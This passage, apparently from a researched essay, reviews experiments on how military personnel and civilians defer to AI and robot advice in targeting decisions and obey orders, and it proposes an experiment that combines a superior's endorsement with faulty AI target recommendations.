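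The researchers' descriptions of the adviser are the part of the experiment that most resembles command pressure. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested, while the description hardly affected the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' reaction as a sign of good judgment, since a tested system usually deserves more trust. But in this experiment, "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. The cadets had no way to know that. A targeting officer whose commander says the software has passed its tests would have no way to know it either, and Patriot crews in 2003 were in a similar position.

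Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review of automation research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. That is consistent with the experience of the artillery targeter whose early doubts about Maven faded.

### Random advice about whether to fire

In another set of experiments, participants had much weaker evidence of their own. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images one at a time, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.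 The researchers reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot warned that it was fallible and that the decision was the participant's, but participants did not know that its answers were random.

The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent. Holbrook and colleagues then repeated the task online with 423 people, who reversed 67 percent of the identifications that the robot disputed. Their accuracy in the disputed rounds fell from 65 to 41 percent. A machine that looked nothing like a person and answered in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

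Whether this was overtrust depends on what participants could have known. They got no feedback on their answers, so the only clue that the robot was guessing was how often it disagreed, which was half the time. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have agreed with a participant who was right 72 percent of the time in

0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 ≈ 68 percent

of rounds. Over the 12 rounds, that is about eight agreements instead of six, a difference few people would notice. Participants who were unsure of their memory and thought the robot was good at reading images were acting sensibly when they gave way. Those who reversed an answer had in fact been less confident in it, at 49 on a scale of 100, than those who stood firm, at 66.

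Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also gave way more often. The researchers conclude that people changed their answers at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, rather than because they saw it as an authority. They caution that they did not try to model real military procedure. A targeting officer can usually look at an image again, so the result applies best to one who has a score but no time to open the evidence behind it.

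### The same advice from a robot and from a person

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cadets defer more to a machine than to a human colleague. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

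The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 percent) changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 advised by a person (48 percent). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had switched changed their answer again.

It is unclear how much of this was deference. Every cadet got the two recommendations in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some may have changed their minds on reflection. The second recommendation was also closer to what many had chosen at first. Few cadets wrote that they were following the adviser, and one who had worked with a human could not remember who the adviser was. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a modest difference between the robot and human advisers. The human adviser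 was also a teammate without authority over the cadets, so the result is weak evidence of how cadets would respond to a commander's advice.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel came much closer to real targeting work. Researchers recreated the interface and functions of an AI system used in targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it deserves trust. Aversion was strongest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

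This contradicts Holbrook and colleagues less than it seems to, because their participants were in a different position, with only a shaky memory of a symbol to weigh against the robot's assessment. Even they were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way, which suggests a similar reluctance to kill on a machine's advice.

The Israeli result also bears on the testimony from Gaza. If military personnel tend to distrust such software when they decide for themselves, a personal tendency to trust machines too much becomes a less convincing explanation for the 20-second approvals, and the army's blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists and the shouting for more targets become more convincing ones. This inference is tentative because the officers who approved targets in October 2023 had just lost friends and relatives, and the experiment's participants may have differed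 from them in their jobs and views of AI.

On-screen explanations may not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made people more likely to misplace their trust, especially if they knew little about AI. A feature that leads officers to accept more recommendations is an improvement only if they still reject the bad ones.

### What officers trust and what they support

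Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed mid-career and senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko, 2023). Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four combined tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, and the fifth, a baseline, specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it on a scale of one to five.

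Trust fell most, by 18.8 percent from the baseline, when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight. It fell by 10.5 percent when AI made strategic decisions under human oversight. Support mostly followed the same pattern, except that officers supported AI for tactical decisions under machine oversight more than any of the other three combinations, and more than they trusted it. They seem to have wanted the speed on the battlefield even though they doubted the system.

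Lushenko suggests that officers may "feel obliged to embrace" kinds of warfare that go against their preferences, because the Army and Navy are planning around such warfare. If he is right, official doctrine can lead officers to back a tool they distrust even when no one directly orders them to. But he did not ask officers whether they felt obliged. They may have backed the tool because they expected it to improve, planned to check its output, or thought a doubtful system was better than none when facing an enemy.

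The officers were a convenience sample, people Lushenko could reach, so the percentages may not hold for the whole military. They were also rating technologies in the abstract, so an officer who gives a system two out of five in a classroom might still approve its targets at headquarters.

Lushenko's second survey experiment, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, varied nine attributes of a hypothetical AI system, including its use, results and oversight. Lushenko (2024) found that service members were generally doubtful about working with machines in a major war. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the rules governing it. Officers had more trust in systems that were precise, did not kill and stayed under human oversight. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), he examined the use of AI for strategic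 decisions. Kahn and colleagues interpret this research as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use it.

### Orders and the sense of agency

Research on obedience to people is much older than research on deference to machines. In experiments that Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 65 percent of participants gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues used real but tolerable shocks in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) to study how orders affect the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions.

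People tend to flatter themselves when asked how responsible they felt, so the researchers measured agency indirectly. Two participants sat facing each other, and one pressed a key marked "SHOCK" or "NO SHOCK". A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the person who had pressed the key estimated the delay. In earlier experiments, people perceived the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily. A shorter estimate therefore suggests a stronger sense of agency.

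Each participant did 60 rounds of free choice and 60 under orders, and earned five cents for every shock in both conditions. The participants were all men, and the soldiers and cadets were Belgian. In the first study, 39 civilian students gave estimates about 0.27 standard deviations longer under orders than when choosing freely, so orders appeared to weaken their sense of agency. The 38 first-year officer cadets showed no clear difference, because their estimates were already long when they chose freely.

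A second study compared 28 new cadets, 30 senior cadets who had become lieutenants, and 27 privates. Privates and new cadets again showed no clear difference in their sense of agency between free choice and orders. The lieutenants, like the civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely. Both the lieutenants and the privates had spent about five years in the military. Caspar and colleagues suggest that following orders makes free choices feel more like orders, and that training officers to answer for their decisions can reverse this.

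The evidence for that explanation is weak. The new cadets in the first study had just begun their training, so the training had had little time to change them. The researchers found no sign that personality explained the result, and the cadets who later stayed in the military had a lower sense of agency than those who left. But the researchers compared different people instead of following the same ones over time. When choosing freely, the lieutenants differed significantly from the privates but not from the new cadets.

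In the first study, half the participants took orders from a uniformed officer and half from a scientist in civilian clothes, and this made no difference to their time estimates. Rank may still matter. The officer had no say over the participants' careers outside the laboratory, and almost nobody disobeyed either experimenter, so the study could not measure whether rank makes refusal harder.

Several people usually share responsibility for a strike, and even the person at the top may not feel fully responsible. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), people who ordered someone else to act showed a weaker sense of agency than people who acted freely. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) cites earlier research in which people in the middle of a chain of command were more likely to accept immoral orders. An analyst who passes a target from the software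 to the commander is also in the middle, but unlike the people in those experiments, the analyst has a professional duty to judge the target.

### Cadets who could refuse

A time estimate is only indirect evidence about refusal, because an officer might feel fully responsible for a strike and still approve it, or feel little responsibility and still refuse. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, measured refusal directly. They put 53 Belgian officer cadets in a brain scanner and compared them with 56 civilians from an earlier study. In each of two sessions, an experimenter's recorded voice ordered 80 shocks to another person's hand, which participants watched on live video.

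In pilot tests nobody refused, because participants thought that refusing would spoil the experiment. The researchers therefore added a short statement telling participants that they did not have to follow the instructions and that the decision was theirs. Every cadet then refused at least once. Between 62 and 66 percent of the cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders, depending on the session, compared with 71 to 75 percent of civilians. Six cadets refused more than 90 percent of the orders.

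The civilians refused more often overall, but the evidence for a difference is modest (p = 0.04). Money may also have contributed to it. Civilians kept what they earned from the shocks, but Belgian cadets are not allowed to earn extra income on duty, so their earnings went to a charity of their choice. A cadet could have reasoned that refusing to give a fairly mild shock would take money from a good cause.

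The link between agency and refusal was also mixed. Cadets with a stronger measured sense of agency refused more often (a correlation of 0.43). Yet participants' time estimates indicated less agency when they refused than when they obeyed, especially among cadets, though this result was inconclusive under a second statistical method. Guilt and sadness about the shocks were more consistently associated with refusal. Training officers to feel in control of their actions might encourage refusal, but the time estimates are weak grounds for assuming so.

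The change after the pilot tests may be more useful to a commander. Participants never refused in the pilots, but all refused at least sometimes after the experimenter told them they could. The researchers did not randomly assign who heard this statement, so they did not properly measure its effect. The statement also came from the person giving the orders, who had nothing to gain from obedience. A colonel who tells subordinates they can refuse but then questions why the target list is short might get a different result.

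### An experiment that combines rank with AI advice

None of these experiments combined an AI's recommendation with pressure from a superior. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures could call for personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. The most direct test would be to give military personnel the same faulty recommendation with and without a superior's endorsement, under a shorter and a longer time limit.

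The participants should be serving intelligence analysts and targeting officers, using a replica system like the one in the Israeli experiment. Each would review target folders that software had supposedly proposed. Most would be sound, so that nobody could score well by rejecting everything. A few would contain a mistake that a careful reader could find, such as a recent photograph of a playground in a folder for a naval base. The researchers would first check that most people find these mistakes when they have plenty of time and no pressure.

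They would then assign participants at random to four groups. Half would hear an officer from their own headquarters say that the list looked good and should go forward that day. The other half would hear the same officer explain the task without giving an opinion. Within each half, some would have ten minutes for each folder and others one minute, which is still enough to open the decisive photograph. Hypothetical results might look like this:

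| Faulty targets approved | No endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 10% | 20% |
| One minute | 25% | 50% |

In this example, the endorsement adds 10 percentage points when people have time and 25 when they do not. Giving reviewers more time would then reduce their superior's influence. If the endorsement added the same amount in both rows, more time would reduce mistakes but not the superior's influence.

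After each decision, participants should also record in confidence whether they think the target is valid, because approvals alone would not reveal whether they believed the software or merely went along with the officer. Someone who approves a target while privately judging it invalid has yielded to pressure. If more people in the endorsement groups believe the faulty targets are valid, the officer has used rank to create trust in the machine. The system's log would record who opened the photograph, which would help separate people who never looked at it from those who looked and misjudged it.

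If each person reviewed one faulty folder, the researchers would need about 200 people who heard the endorsement and 200 who did not to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 10 to 20 percent. Testing whether the endorsement's effect is 10 points larger under the short limit would take about four times as many people. Using several faulty folders per person would reduce both sample sizes. The researchers could later add groups that are explicitly told they may refuse, or that believe a human analyst proposed the targets.

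Participants would know that nobody was going to die, and some would guess what the researchers were looking for. Officers might also hesitate to reject a list in front of a real superior. The experiment is meant to measure that hesitation, but rejecting the list could harm their careers, so the superior should never see individual results. The researchers should also explain the deception afterward. A large exercise would be a practical place to run the experiment. XVIII Airborne Corps, for example, could add some faulty targets to one of its 90-day accuracy checks and have a senior officer endorse the list for half the analysts.
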